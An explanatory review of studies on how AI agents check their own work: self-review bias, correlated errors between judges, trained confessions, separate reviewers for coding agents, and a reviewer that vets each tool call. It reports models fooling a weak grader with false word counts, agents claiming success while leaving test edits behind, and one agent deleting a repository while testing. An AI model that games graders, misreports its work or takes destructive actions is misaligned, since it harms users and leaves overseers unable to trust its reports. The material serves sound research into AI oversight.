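Khullar and colleagues compare their result to the way people put more money into a failing project because they started it. They also suggest that models are lenient because developers train them to behave like coherent agents, and condemning their own last reply would make them less coherent. Neither idea fully explains why another model's patch in the same position has less effect. The rating seems to depend both on the patch's position and on some sign that the rater wrote it.

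Moving the action to a fresh context removes the position effect by definition, but the practical gain may be small. In *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 looked for 150 planted errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. Reviews were scored with F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A review in a new conversation scored 28.6% and a single review in the original conversation scored 27.1%, which is not a significant difference. A second review in the original conversation scored 21.7%, significantly worse than the fresh review. Song excluded one set of same-conversation reviews because the records could not be verified. With that set included, the fresh review would also have been significantly better than a single review in the original conversation.

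Song's reviewers had to list faults, while Khullar and colleagues asked for a score. Being lenient may be harder when the task is to find something wrong. Thirty items are also too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output over other models'. It can occur in a fresh context because the text still carries the model's stylistic habits. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for one Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the average gap by about 0.09 places.

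Comparing ranks for the same answer prevents a strong model from looking biased just because it writes good answers, but it does not prove that style causes self-preference. A model with wrong information about a drug would include the error in its answer and then rate that answer highly as a judge, which would also look like self-preference. Doctors had not finished checking the answers, so the experiment cannot yet distinguish a preference for style from a repeated factual error.

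Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tried to separate self-preference from uncertainty by looking at questions the judge had got wrong. They measured how often the judge voted for its own wrong answer, then replaced that answer with another model's wrong answer and measured again. On a reading test, for example, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers 35.3% of the vote, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave the other model's. In the four earlier studies they repeated, about 90% of the apparent self-preference came from judges being unsure about hard questions. An unsure judge would be just as unreliable in a fresh context, and would also be unreliable when judging other models' work.

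In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style as a factor. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and the same models then scored the selections. Self-preference disappeared from the overall scores after the researchers controlled for the selections' quality and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

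Labels did affect scores in that experiment. Judges rated a selection about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt labeled it "your own selection" than when it credited another language model, regardless of who had actually made it. Khullar and colleagues found that stated authorship made little difference, but the sizes are similar. Chae's shift is about 7% of the available range, and half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. A developer can easily avoid the problem by not telling the reviewer who proposed the action.

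A reviewer that uses a different model may still make the same mistakes as the model it reviews. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own.

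Adding reviewers does not solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes in a panel of *k* judges is roughly

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

where *r* is the average correlation between the judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. On 51 of 1,000 items all nine judges were wrong, when independent judges would almost never have been. Some of these items were ones that people also disagree about, so the models may do better where there is a clear right answer.

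For a gate, the important number is how often the executor makes a mistake that the reviewer then accepts. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the closely related case in which two models judge the same false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates *a* and *b*, and their errors have correlation *r*, then

share of false claims that both accept = *ab* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

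Suppose a model and its reviewer each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found within model families using one method, this rises to 9.8%. A reviewer from another family lowers the correlation to 0.26 and the rate of shared errors to 8.2%. A reviewer from the same family that accepts only 10% of false claims lowers that rate to 6.3%, if the correlation stays at 0.36. In this example, halving the reviewer's error rate helps more than switching to another family.

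The measured benefit of changing model family was even smaller. Across 15 models, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With a second method, which also read the models' internal activity instead of their written answers, the rates were 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families, so changing family did not help.

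A second model may help more in open-ended review. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reused the 150 planted errors and added reviewers from other companies. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7%. Two separate Claude reviews shared about 52% of their findings, compared with 37% to 46% for a Claude review and one by another company's model. Moving Claude's review to a fresh context barely changed which errors it found.

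Part of that gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, since the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. The lightest outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Even the mixed pair missed 65 of the 150 errors. Separate critics have also improved results on coding tasks, but those gains do not by themselves show that independence was the reason.

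### What only the executor knows

There is still a good argument for asking the executor. An outside reviewer has to infer from a command why the executor chose it, and a command with a harmful purpose can look routine. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model reporting on its own answer can draw on the internal processing that produced it, including parts it never put into words. A reviewer that starts from a fresh context doesn't have this information.

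*How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to make such reports honest through training. The model first answers the user as usual. A system message then asks for a confession, in which the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. The main answer has to serve several goals that can conflict, but a separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and the result never changes the reward for the main answer.

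OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and gave it tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, not just those with violations. If the model had broken instructions in half the cases, it would have left about one violation in eleven unconfessed.

In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a grader weak enough for the model to fool. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model fooled the grader by writing false word counts after its sentences, then wrote in its confession that the counts were wrong. As training went on, the model fooled the grader more often in its main answers, but it came to confess nearly every time it had not complied.

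Barak and colleagues explain this with an example. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, cheating earns more reward. When it later has to confess, it can easily show how it cheated. As long as the grader accepts that evidence more than half the time, an honest confession earns more reward than trying to fool the grader again.

Most missed confessions came from confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. This seriously limits confession as a check on agents, because an executor that believes `scans-2021` is clutter has nothing to confess. Confession is better suited to deliberate shortcuts, while over-eager actions and plain errors may need a reviewer that does not share the executor's belief.

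It is also unclear how much the inside knowledge helps. Barak and colleagues have not yet tested whether a model's confessions are more accurate about its own transcripts than about another model's. When they gave a separate monitor the confession instead of the model's written reasoning, the monitor often did worse, although some of the tests were poorly suited to confessions.

Confessions take place in the same kind of conversation where Khullar and colleagues found the bias, but the models they tested had no special training to confess, so the two results are compatible. A confession also comes after the answer, too late to stop an action. Other researchers have trained agents to report their own misbehaviour as it happens, which gives the harness a signal during the run.

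## Seventeen ways to check a coding agent's work

A model that judges its own work leniently may still improve it by checking, so a developer also needs to know whether a check improves the work and how much it costs. Researchers began measuring this in 2023 with models that criticised and rewrote their own answers.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had one model write an answer, comment on it and revise it, for up to four rounds. Across seven tasks, the revised answers scored about 20 percentage points higher on average. The gains were large when the model had to make a reply more engaging or fit 20 to 30 required words into a sentence. On mathematics problems the gain was at most 0.2 points, because the model rarely found its mistakes. ChatGPT's feedback on these problems was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases.

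*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) gave the model more information. Its agent attempted a task, received a signal of success or failure, wrote a note about what had gone wrong, and read the note before trying again. In programming tasks, the signal came from running tests the model had written. On 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% unaided, 68% with both tests and notes, and 52% with notes but no tests. Without tests, the model could not tell when its program was already right, and it damaged working code by editing it.

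However, tests the model writes contain the same misunderstandings as its code. Among programs that passed the model's own tests, 1.4% were wrong on one Python benchmark and 16.3% on another, where Reflexion scored slightly below the unaided model.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes some of the earlier optimism about self-correction to several experiments that used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which prevented it from changing a right answer to a wrong one. Without that help, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and to 89.0% after two. Huang and colleagues also traced part of Self-Refine's gain to a weak first prompt. When they stated the requirements of the required-words task more clearly in that prompt, the model scored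 81.8% on its first attempt and 75.1% after correcting itself.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed this research and found no convincing case of a model correcting itself on general tasks through prompting alone. Self-correction worked when the model had reliable outside evidence, such as the result of running a program. Models could usually fix a fault once they had good feedback, but struggled to produce that feedback themselves.

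A coding agent can usually check its code by running it. The harness can leave this to the executor, prompt the executor to do it at chosen moments, or assign it to a separate reviewer.

### The designs and the tests

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 ways to check a coding agent's work. This group, from Cornell University and Alibaba, is different from Zhang and colleagues at Transluce. The designs fall into four layers, according to when the check happens and who does it.

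- **Initial instructions (two designs).** Before the work starts, the harness tells the executor to run its finished work, look at the output and fix any faults. One design puts this in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions, and the other in the user's request.
- **Reminders (three designs).** The harness repeats the advice during the work, either after each edit or every few turns, up to four times.
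- **Self-checks at completion (eight designs).** When the executor tries to finish, the harness sends it back to reread its changes, run them, or simply keep working.
- **Separate review (four designs).** Another model starts in a fresh context with the task description and access to the executor's sandbox. It runs its own tests and returns its findings, and the executor then revises the work.

Zhang and colleagues call the third layer "completion gates", but these checks only delay the end of the run and don't block any tool call.

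The executors were seven models from Chinese developers: Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash, Kimi-K2.7-Code and MiniMax-M2.5. The separate reviewer was always Qwen3.7-Plus. After a pilot, Zhang and colleagues picked 31 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, whose tasks include configuring a web server and translating an old program into a newer language. They were aiming for a mix of tasks that models usually solved, sometimes solved or usually failed. They took about 30 more from SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench.

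Each model was to attempt each task three times under each design, in a new sandbox each time. Automatic tests graded the results. One more success raises a model's score on either benchmark by about one percentage point.

Zhang and colleagues calculated costs by multiplying the number of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) by list prices on Alibaba's cloud service. They included the executor's work, the review and any revision, and divided the total by the cost of the same model working without an added check. The figures do not include the value of people's waiting time.

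### Gains and costs

Without an added check, the models solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. The table gives the average gains across the seven models, in percentage points, and the cost as a multiple of the baseline.

| Check | Terminal-Bench gain | SWE-bench Verified gain | Terminal-Bench cost | SWE-bench Verified cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
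| Initial instructions | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 1.03 to 1.08 | 0.93 to 0.94 |
| Reminders | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.90 to 1.12 | 0.85 to 0.89 |
| Self-check: early request to run the work again | 4.8 | 4.1 | 1.13 | 1.20 |
| Self-check: message that the task is unfinished (three designs) | 2.1 to 6.0 | 4.1 to 6.2 | 1.60 to 1.76 | 1.48 to 1.56 |
| Separate reviewer | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.13 to 1.25 | 1.00 to 1.04 |

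The other four self-checks at completion gained 0.7 to 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench and between −0.5 and 1.5 on SWE-bench Verified.

In the most accurate self-check, with gains of 6.0 and 6.2 points, the harness sent the executor the message "an automated verification pass has determined this task is NOT complete". No such pass had taken place, and the message was the same whether the work was right or wrong. The check worked best when the harness sent the message early, once 80% of the time limit had passed, which left the executor time for repairs.

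In the version that waited for the executor to finish, the typical run continued for another 12 to 19 steps, depending on the model, compared with 4 to 6 after a request to reread the changes. The executor changed files after 86% to 96% of these false rejections. The extra steps and edits explain the high cost, and editing is risky when the work is already correct. The average still rose, presumably because enough of the rejected work was wrong.

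Reminders worked surprisingly well for their cost. Without them, the models ran a recognisable check after only about 6% to 14% of the turns in which they edited something. When the harness sent a user message after each edit reminding them to check, they did so within two turns 58% to 72% of the time. These reminders raised the Terminal-Bench score by 5.4 points, nearly as much as the weakest separate review, but lowered the SWE-bench Verified score by 0.3 points.

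Separate review had the best combination of accuracy and cost. Its cost ratio was 1.00 even though the total includes the reviewer, so the executor must have cost slightly less in those runs than in the baseline runs.

The low cost also depends on using a cheap reviewer, Qwen3.7-Plus, which costs about a sixth as much as Qwen3.7-Max per input token and less than a quarter as much per output token. In a later test on Terminal-Bench, four reviews cost about 14 cents per run, or 3.5 cents each, and a run with a single review cost a total of 47 cents. At Qwen3.7-Max's prices, that single review would cost roughly 16 to 21 cents and bring the total to about 60 to 65 cents. For DeepSeek V4-Flash, even the cheap reviewer was more expensive than the executor.

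Small differences between the designs mean little. If each run were an independent trial with a 55% chance of success, the standard error would be about 7 points for one model's gain and about 3 points for the average gain across seven models. The true errors are probably smaller, because every design ran on the same tasks. But the highest score among eight self-checks will tend to overstate how good that design is, and baseline runs that scored low by chance would inflate the gains of many designs at once.

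### Where review did nothing or hurt

Results vary a good deal around the averages. Four review designs, seven models and two benchmarks give 56 results. Accuracy rose in 45, stayed the same in six and fell in five.

| Separate review design | No gain on Terminal-Bench | No gain on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Guided by the executor's claims, changes only | DeepSeek V4-Pro (0.0), DeepSeek V4-Flash (0.0) | Qwen3.7-Max (−1.1), DeepSeek V4-Flash (−3.4) |
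| Guided by the task, changes only | GLM-5.2 (0.0), Kimi-K2.7-Code (−1.2) | Qwen3.7-Max (0.0), GLM-5.2 (0.0) |
| Guided by the executor's claims, whole trajectory | None | DeepSeek V4-Pro (0.0) |
| Guided by the task, whole trajectory | None | GLM-5.2 (−3.4), DeepSeek V4-Flash (−2.3) |

The largest loss is 3.4 points, or about three runs, so any one of these losses could be chance. But review can do damage. The reviewer had instructions to be strict and give no benefit of the doubt, which invites objections to good work. After an objection, the executor revised the work and the harness accepted the new version without another review, so a mistaken objection could lead to a revision that broke something without anyone catching it.

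On SWE-bench Verified, much of the benefit also comes from one model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, which gained between 13.8 and 20.7 points from separate review. Without Kimi, the four designs' average gains fall to between 1.9 and 4.8 points, while the best self-check gains 6.7. The main argument for a separate reviewer on that benchmark is therefore its lower cost. The evidence that it also produces more correct work is stronger on Terminal-Bench.

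Zhang and colleagues then tried two ways of adding more review on Terminal-Bench, using the design in which the reviewer reads the changes and tests the executor's claims. In one, the executor revised its work between rounds of review. In the other, several reviewers separately checked the same work, and the executor answered all their objections in a single revision.

| Amount of review | Accuracy | Cost per run |
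|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| Up to two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| Up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |
| Two reviewers, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Four reviewers, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |

A second round added 2.9 points for 14 cents, while the next two together added only 0.5 points for another 16 cents. Using four reviewers worked about as well as running four rounds and cost 19% less. Reviewing cost the same in both cases, but the executor spent less time on one combined revision than on several separate ones.

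Again, the average did not hold for every model. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%. Adding reviewers also causes more good work to be sent back, because in this design one objection is enough. If each reviewer wrongly objected to 10% of good work, and their errors were independent, four reviewers would send back 34% of it. Four copies of the same model make many of the same errors, so they would send back less good work than that, but they would also find fewer faults than four independent reviewers.

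### A missed date and a damaged repository

In one Terminal-Bench task, the executor had to write a regular expression (a text-search pattern) to find dates in a log file, but only on lines that also contained an IP address.

MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a pattern that found a date only if it came after the address. In the baseline run, the pattern passed all 39 examples the model tested it on, so none of them can have expected a match for a date that came before the address. The model's tests contained the same wrong assumption as the pattern, and the work failed the benchmark's own tests.

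In a run with separate review, the same model, acting as executor, again stated that its pattern worked. The reviewer tested the pattern on the line "logged 2024-05-20 from 192.168.1.1" and got no match. It reported that the pattern met seven of eight requirements but failed when the date came first. The executor's first repair also failed on that line. After several more turns, it saved a corrected pattern, which passed.

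The reviewer had supplied a specific input, the result and the requirement it broke. Kamoi and colleagues found that models could use this kind of outside feedback. In another run, MiniMax-M2.5 found the fault without a separate reviewer. After receiving a message that its task was unfinished, it ran 26 more tests, all of which passed, then tried a date before the address, found the mistake and fixed it. So the executor could question its assumption, but it stopped too soon in the baseline run.

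Testing can also ruin work that is already good. In another task, the executor had to set up a Git server, which stores successive versions of a project. Whenever someone sent in a new version of the main or development branch, the server had to publish it on a web page.

Kimi-K2.7-Code built the server and reported that it worked. The harness then prompted it to run the system as a real user would. The model wrote a full test, added test text to both branches and published them. It reported success without removing the text, and the work failed the final grading. In the baseline run, the model also changed the pages but restored the required content before finishing, and the work passed.

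Qwen3.7-Max, which was also told at the start to run its finished work, failed the same task in a different way. While preparing for another test, it deleted the repository, including the script that published new versions. It rebuilt both but failed the final test, which its baseline run passed.

These failures happened because the model tested the only copy of its work. Running a calculation twice usually changes nothing, but sending a new version to a live server changes what the server holds. A test can therefore do harm, and telling the agent to test more thoroughly makes harmful tests more frequent. A developer can reduce the risk by having the agent test a copy of the sandbox, or by saving the finished state and restoring it after each test.

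Separate review does not remove this danger. Zhang and colleagues did not allow the reviewer to change the deliverable, and its prompt told it to keep test files in a temporary folder. But the reviewer could run commands in the executor's live sandbox. If only the prompt enforced the ban on changes, the ban depended on voluntary compliance, as it would in a self-check. The ban also limits what the reviewer can learn, since the natural way to test whether a Git server publishes new versions is to send it one.

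### The changes or the whole trajectory

All four separate-review designs gave the reviewer the task description, the executor's changes and the sandbox. Two also included the trajectory, with the executor's reasoning and messages. Zhang and colleagues also varied the reviewer's approach. The reviewer either based its checks on the task alone or also tried to disprove each of the executor's claims.

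| What the reviewer read | Approach | Terminal-Bench gain | SWE-bench Verified gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Executor's claims | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Changes | Task alone | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| Trajectory | Executor's claims | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| Trajectory | Task alone | 9.5 | 3.9 |

The trajectory helped on Terminal-Bench, by 2.5 points with one approach and 2.6 with the other. On SWE-bench Verified, it helped with one approach and hurt with the other, possibly because the changed lines usually contain the whole bug fix, while a terminal job may involve installed software and running services that a list of changed files does not show. The Terminal-Bench comparison is slightly uneven, though, because Zhang and colleagues measured the first design against a baseline of 56.8% and the others against 55.1%.

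The study also included 18 visual and interactive tasks, such as building a playable game or a 3D lamp that a customer can customise. Human raters compared each result with the baseline version without knowing which was which. Net preference was the share of wins minus the share of losses. It was 21.2 points with a reviewer that read only the changes and 13.2 with one that also read the trajectory. When the instructions required the reviewer to look at the finished product on screen, the figures rose to 23.8 and 21.6, respectively.

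Most of that average came from Qwen3.8-Max, whose net preference was between 71 and 92 points under the four designs. Without that model, the figures without required viewing fall to about 11 points for changes and 4 for the trajectory. Reading only the changes still leads by about 7 points, nearly the same as before, but both kinds of review look much less useful than they did with Qwen3.8-Max included.

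Reading the trajectory made the reviewer 29% to 43% more expensive on the two coding benchmarks. A review without the trajectory costs about 3.5 cents, so this adds only 1 to 1.5 cents to a run that costs 47 cents. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the reviewer the task and the changes by default. For work that mostly alters a running system, their Terminal-Bench results suggest the trajectory may be worth the extra cost.

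The trajectory also exposes the reviewer to the executor's arguments, so the reviewer was instructed not to trust the executor's reasoning or its reports of passing tests. Song tested a more extreme restriction, in which reviewer models from other companies saw the finished work but not the original request. Two weaker models scored 2.2 and 3.0 points higher on F1, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.2 points lower. Song did not test these small differences for significance, and they depended on how failed sessions were counted. Hiding the request would be a poor choice for most agent work anyway, because the reviewer could not tell if the executor had done the wrong job.

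### What produced the benefit

Zhang and colleagues' experiment cannot separate the effect of a fresh context from that of a different model, because Qwen3.7-Plus did every separate review and was never the executor. A fresh context avoids self-attribution bias, but a different model may also notice different faults. Separating the two effects would require also having each executor's own model review the work in a fresh context.

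The self-checks also had shorter instructions, a few sentences at most. The reviewer received several hundred words telling it to make a weighted list of requirements, work out the expected answers independently and try inputs at the limits of what the program should accept. An executor with the same instructions might have caught more of its own mistakes.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the model, using Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as both writers and reviewers on 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run the program, and it returned a final version itself.

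| Writer | No review | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 91.4% |

GPT-5.5 did better when Claude reviewed its programs. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed three and broke 13 that had worked. The reviewer's ability seems to have mattered more than whether it was a different model from the writer. Claude alone beat both mixed pairs. It cost 23 cents and took 86 seconds per problem, compared with 44 cents and 112 seconds for GPT-5.5 with a Claude review. A developer who can afford the stronger model as a reviewer should first consider having it write the code.

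Qwen3.7-Plus helped most executors even though it was a cheap model. A plausible reason is that it could run the work. A failed test gives the executor evidence that it can reproduce, so it doesn't have to rely on the reviewer's judgement. Zhang and colleagues did not test a reviewer that couldn't run the work, so this explanation is a guess, though it fits the earlier findings on self-correction.

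Running the work helps only if the reviewer knows what the result should be. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested whether review stops agents from building on false assumptions. Ten models reviewed pairs of programs written for the same request, one correct and one wrong. Seven lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs, and three strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Each reviewer judged both programs correctly in only 4% to 19% of the pairs. Zhang and colleagues' reviewer had a detailed task description to check against, which real users often don't provide.

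The choice of tasks also limits the results. Zhang and colleagues deliberately included tasks with room for improvement, so the gains may be smaller on a developer's ordinary work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) warns that the benchmark is "increasingly contaminated", meaning that its problems or solutions have appeared in training data. Any kind of check helps less when the model has already memorized the fix.

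Time can also run out. In a Terminal-Bench task about cancelling jobs safely, the reviewer correctly found that GLM-5.2's program did not finish its clean-up. The run reached its 45-minute limit before the executor finished repairing the program, and it failed the task.

None of the 17 designs could block an individual action before it ran. The reviewer read the changes after the executor had run its commands, whereas Apple tested a reviewer before each tool call. The benchmarks also measured task success, not harm avoided. They caught the damage to the Git server because they graded the server itself. An executor that deleted `scans-2021` to make room for a correct program could still have received full marks.

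## Apple's test of a reviewer before each tool call

A reviewer that judges every tool call before it runs can prevent mistakes that no later check could repair, but it can also lead the executor to change correct calls. *Reinforced Agent* (Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh, 2026) measured both effects at Apple. The executor was the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, an old model by 2026, so the study is useful for understanding the trade-off but not for judging how well agents perform today.

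Ta and colleagues chose to review tool calls before they run because mistakes can be hard to undo. An agent that wrongly deletes an alarm can restore it only if the alarm's old settings are still in its conversation, and keeping all such information becomes impractical in long jobs.

### The review loop

In one example, a user asks for the weather in New York City, and the executor proposes a call that requests the temperature in Celsius. The harness holds the call and sends it to the reviewer with the conversation so far. The reviewer returns its reasoning, a brief message and a verdict on whether the call contains an error. Here it marks the call as an error because a request about an American city should use Fahrenheit. The harness adds this feedback to the executor's conversation, the executor proposes a revised call, and the reviewer approves it.

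The loop ends when the reviewer approves the call or the loop reaches its round limit, which was five in the main experiments. Ta and colleagues describe no step in which the harness permanently refuses a call, so a call that still fails review in the last round presumably runs anyway. That would make the reviewer a weaker check than a gate that blocks rejected calls.

In the tests with long conversations, the agent and the reviewer were both GPT-4o, run in separate calls, so any gain there came from a second pass by the same model.

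### Telecom supplied the gain

The long conversations came from *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. One model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow the company's written policy while it looks up and changes records. In the telephone company's tasks, the customer can also act, for example by switching off airplane mode on a simulated phone.

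Besides the feedback loop, Ta and colleagues had the executor write five candidate replies, and the reviewer either picked one directly or scored each one. They ran each method with a short, general prompt for the reviewer and with a longer one written for τ²-Bench. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Reviewer's prompt | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Average |
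|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | None | 42.0 | 62.9 | 41.2 | 48.7 |
| Feedback loop | Short | 40.7 | 62.6 | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Feedback loop | Longer | 40.7 | 58.5 | 59.6 | 52.9 |
| Pick one of five | Short | 42.7 | 61.1 | 38.0 | 47.3 |
| Pick one of five | Longer | 48.0 | 61.4 | 48.2 | 52.5 |
| Score all five | Short | 47.3 | 60.5 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Score all five | Longer | 46.7 | 65.8 | 48.8 | 53.8 |

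The best average, 55.8%, is 7.1 points above the baseline. All of the gain comes from telecom, where about 78 more conversations succeeded out of roughly 340. The airline agent succeeded in two fewer conversations out of 150 and the retail agent in one fewer out of roughly 340, which could easily be chance. Picking the best of six set-ups overstates the gain a little, but the telecom improvement is too large to be luck, and the loop with the longer prompt also raised the telecom score by 18 points.

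Telecom tasks may simply suit a reviewer. Barres and colleagues wrote step-by-step troubleshooting procedures into the telecom policy, so a reviewer can compare each proposed call with the next step. They also graded telecom tasks only on the final state, such as whether the phone had service, so an agent could still pass after a roundabout conversation.

The airline result may also understate what a reviewer can do. According to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. A reviewer that enforces the policy correctly can lose marks on such tasks. *MAD-OPD* (2026) used a later release of τ²-Bench with more than 75 fixes to the airline and retail tasks. If Ta and colleagues ran the uncorrected tasks, some of the failures they recorded were due to faulty tasks, not the agent.

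With the longer prompt, the reviewer had to check the policy and any preconditions before approving an action. This prompt lowered the average in the feedback loop but raised it when the reviewer chose among five candidates. A long list of requirements gives a reviewer more reasons to object, and in the feedback loop each objection makes the executor try again. A reviewer that must choose one of five candidates can use the same list to rank them without rejecting them all.

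### Errors removed and errors added

Ta and colleagues also sorted the failures by type. Their results are in the first two columns of figures below. Each column adds up to 100%, so an error's share can grow just because other errors have become rarer. The last two columns correct for this by multiplying each share by the average failure rate, which fell from 51.3% to 44.2%. This correction assumes that the breakdown describes the best set-up.

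| Type of error | Share of failures, no reviewer | Share of failures, with reviewer | Share of all conversations, no reviewer | Share of all conversations, with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the company's policy | 31% | 18% | 15.9% | 8.0% |
| Overlooking something in the conversation | 24% | 15% | 12.3% | 6.6% |
| Choosing the wrong tool | 19% | 22% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| Giving a tool the wrong details | 16% | 18% | 8.2% | 8.0% |
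| Talking too much | 10% | 27% | 5.1% | 11.9% |

The reviewer roughly halved policy violations and missed context. In an airline example, the executor tried to book a flight without first checking that a seat was available, and the reviewer pointed this out. The reviewer did not reduce wrong tools or wrong details, which made up a larger share of failures only because other failures fell. A reviewer running the same model as the executor can check a call against a written rule, but it is apparently no better at choosing the right tool.

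The reviewer caused the extra talking. Ta and colleagues had first noticed why on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), where they tested single requests. The agent receives a request and some tools, and the grader checks only whether it makes the right call, or no call if none of the tools fits. The reviewer kept marking correct calls as incomplete because they came without results or an explanation for the user, even though the harness had not yet run the call. This led to needless extra rounds in 23% of cases. Telling the reviewer that a tool call counts as a complete reply cut the figure to 8%.

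Most of the improvement on BFCL came from requests that no tool could serve. With GPT-4o reviewing under its first prompt, the executor recognised 89.6% of these, up from 84.9%. Its accuracy when a suitable tool existed barely changed, rising from 90.9% to 91.4%. On a harder set of requests from outside contributors, recognition rose from 77.6% to 82.2%, but accuracy with a suitable tool fell from 79.2% to 77.5%. The reviewer seems to have made the executor more hesitant, which helps only when it should not call a tool.

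A developer can improve a separate reviewer without changing the executor. Ta and colleagues used a model to analyze the reviewer's wrong verdicts and rewrite the reviewer's prompt, which grew from 358 tokens to 1,599. With GPT-5 mini as the reviewer, accuracy on the standard set rose from 91.0% to 92.5% when a suitable tool was available and from 87.6% to 90.4% when none was. On the outside contributors' requests, the new prompt again helped only when no suitable tool was available.

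### How often a reviewer can afford to be wrong

Suppose the executor is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer gets it to fix a share *h* of those errors, but also to spoil a share *k* of the answers that were right. Review then turns *he* of all cases from wrong to right, and *k*(1 − *e*) from right to wrong:

change in accuracy = *he* − *k*(1 − *e*)

Review therefore helps only if *he* is greater than *k*(1 − *e*). Dividing both sides by *ke* gives the break-even rule:

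*h*/*k* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

The better the executor, the more fixes the reviewer needs for its mistakes to be worth it.

| Executor's error rate *e* | *h*/*k* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 48% | 1.1 |
| 25% | 3 |
| 9% | 10.1 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 2% | 49 |

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same rule for any extra model call that revises an answer. When the executor is right 95% of the time, even a reviewer that fixes every error will lower accuracy if it makes more than one in 19 right answers wrong.

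Ta and colleagues report two rates, helpfulness and harmfulness, that look like *h* and *k*. Their best reviewer in this comparison, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, scored 36.8% for helpfulness and 11.7% for harmfulness on BFCL, which they describe as a benefit-to-risk ratio of about 3 to 1. But the executor was wrong on only about 9% of the requests that had a suitable tool, and at that error rate the rule requires a ratio above 10 to 1. Fixing 36.8% of the errors would add 3.3 points to accuracy, and spoiling 11.7% of the right answers would remove 10.6. Accuracy should therefore have fallen by about 7 points, but it rose from 90.9% to 91.8%.

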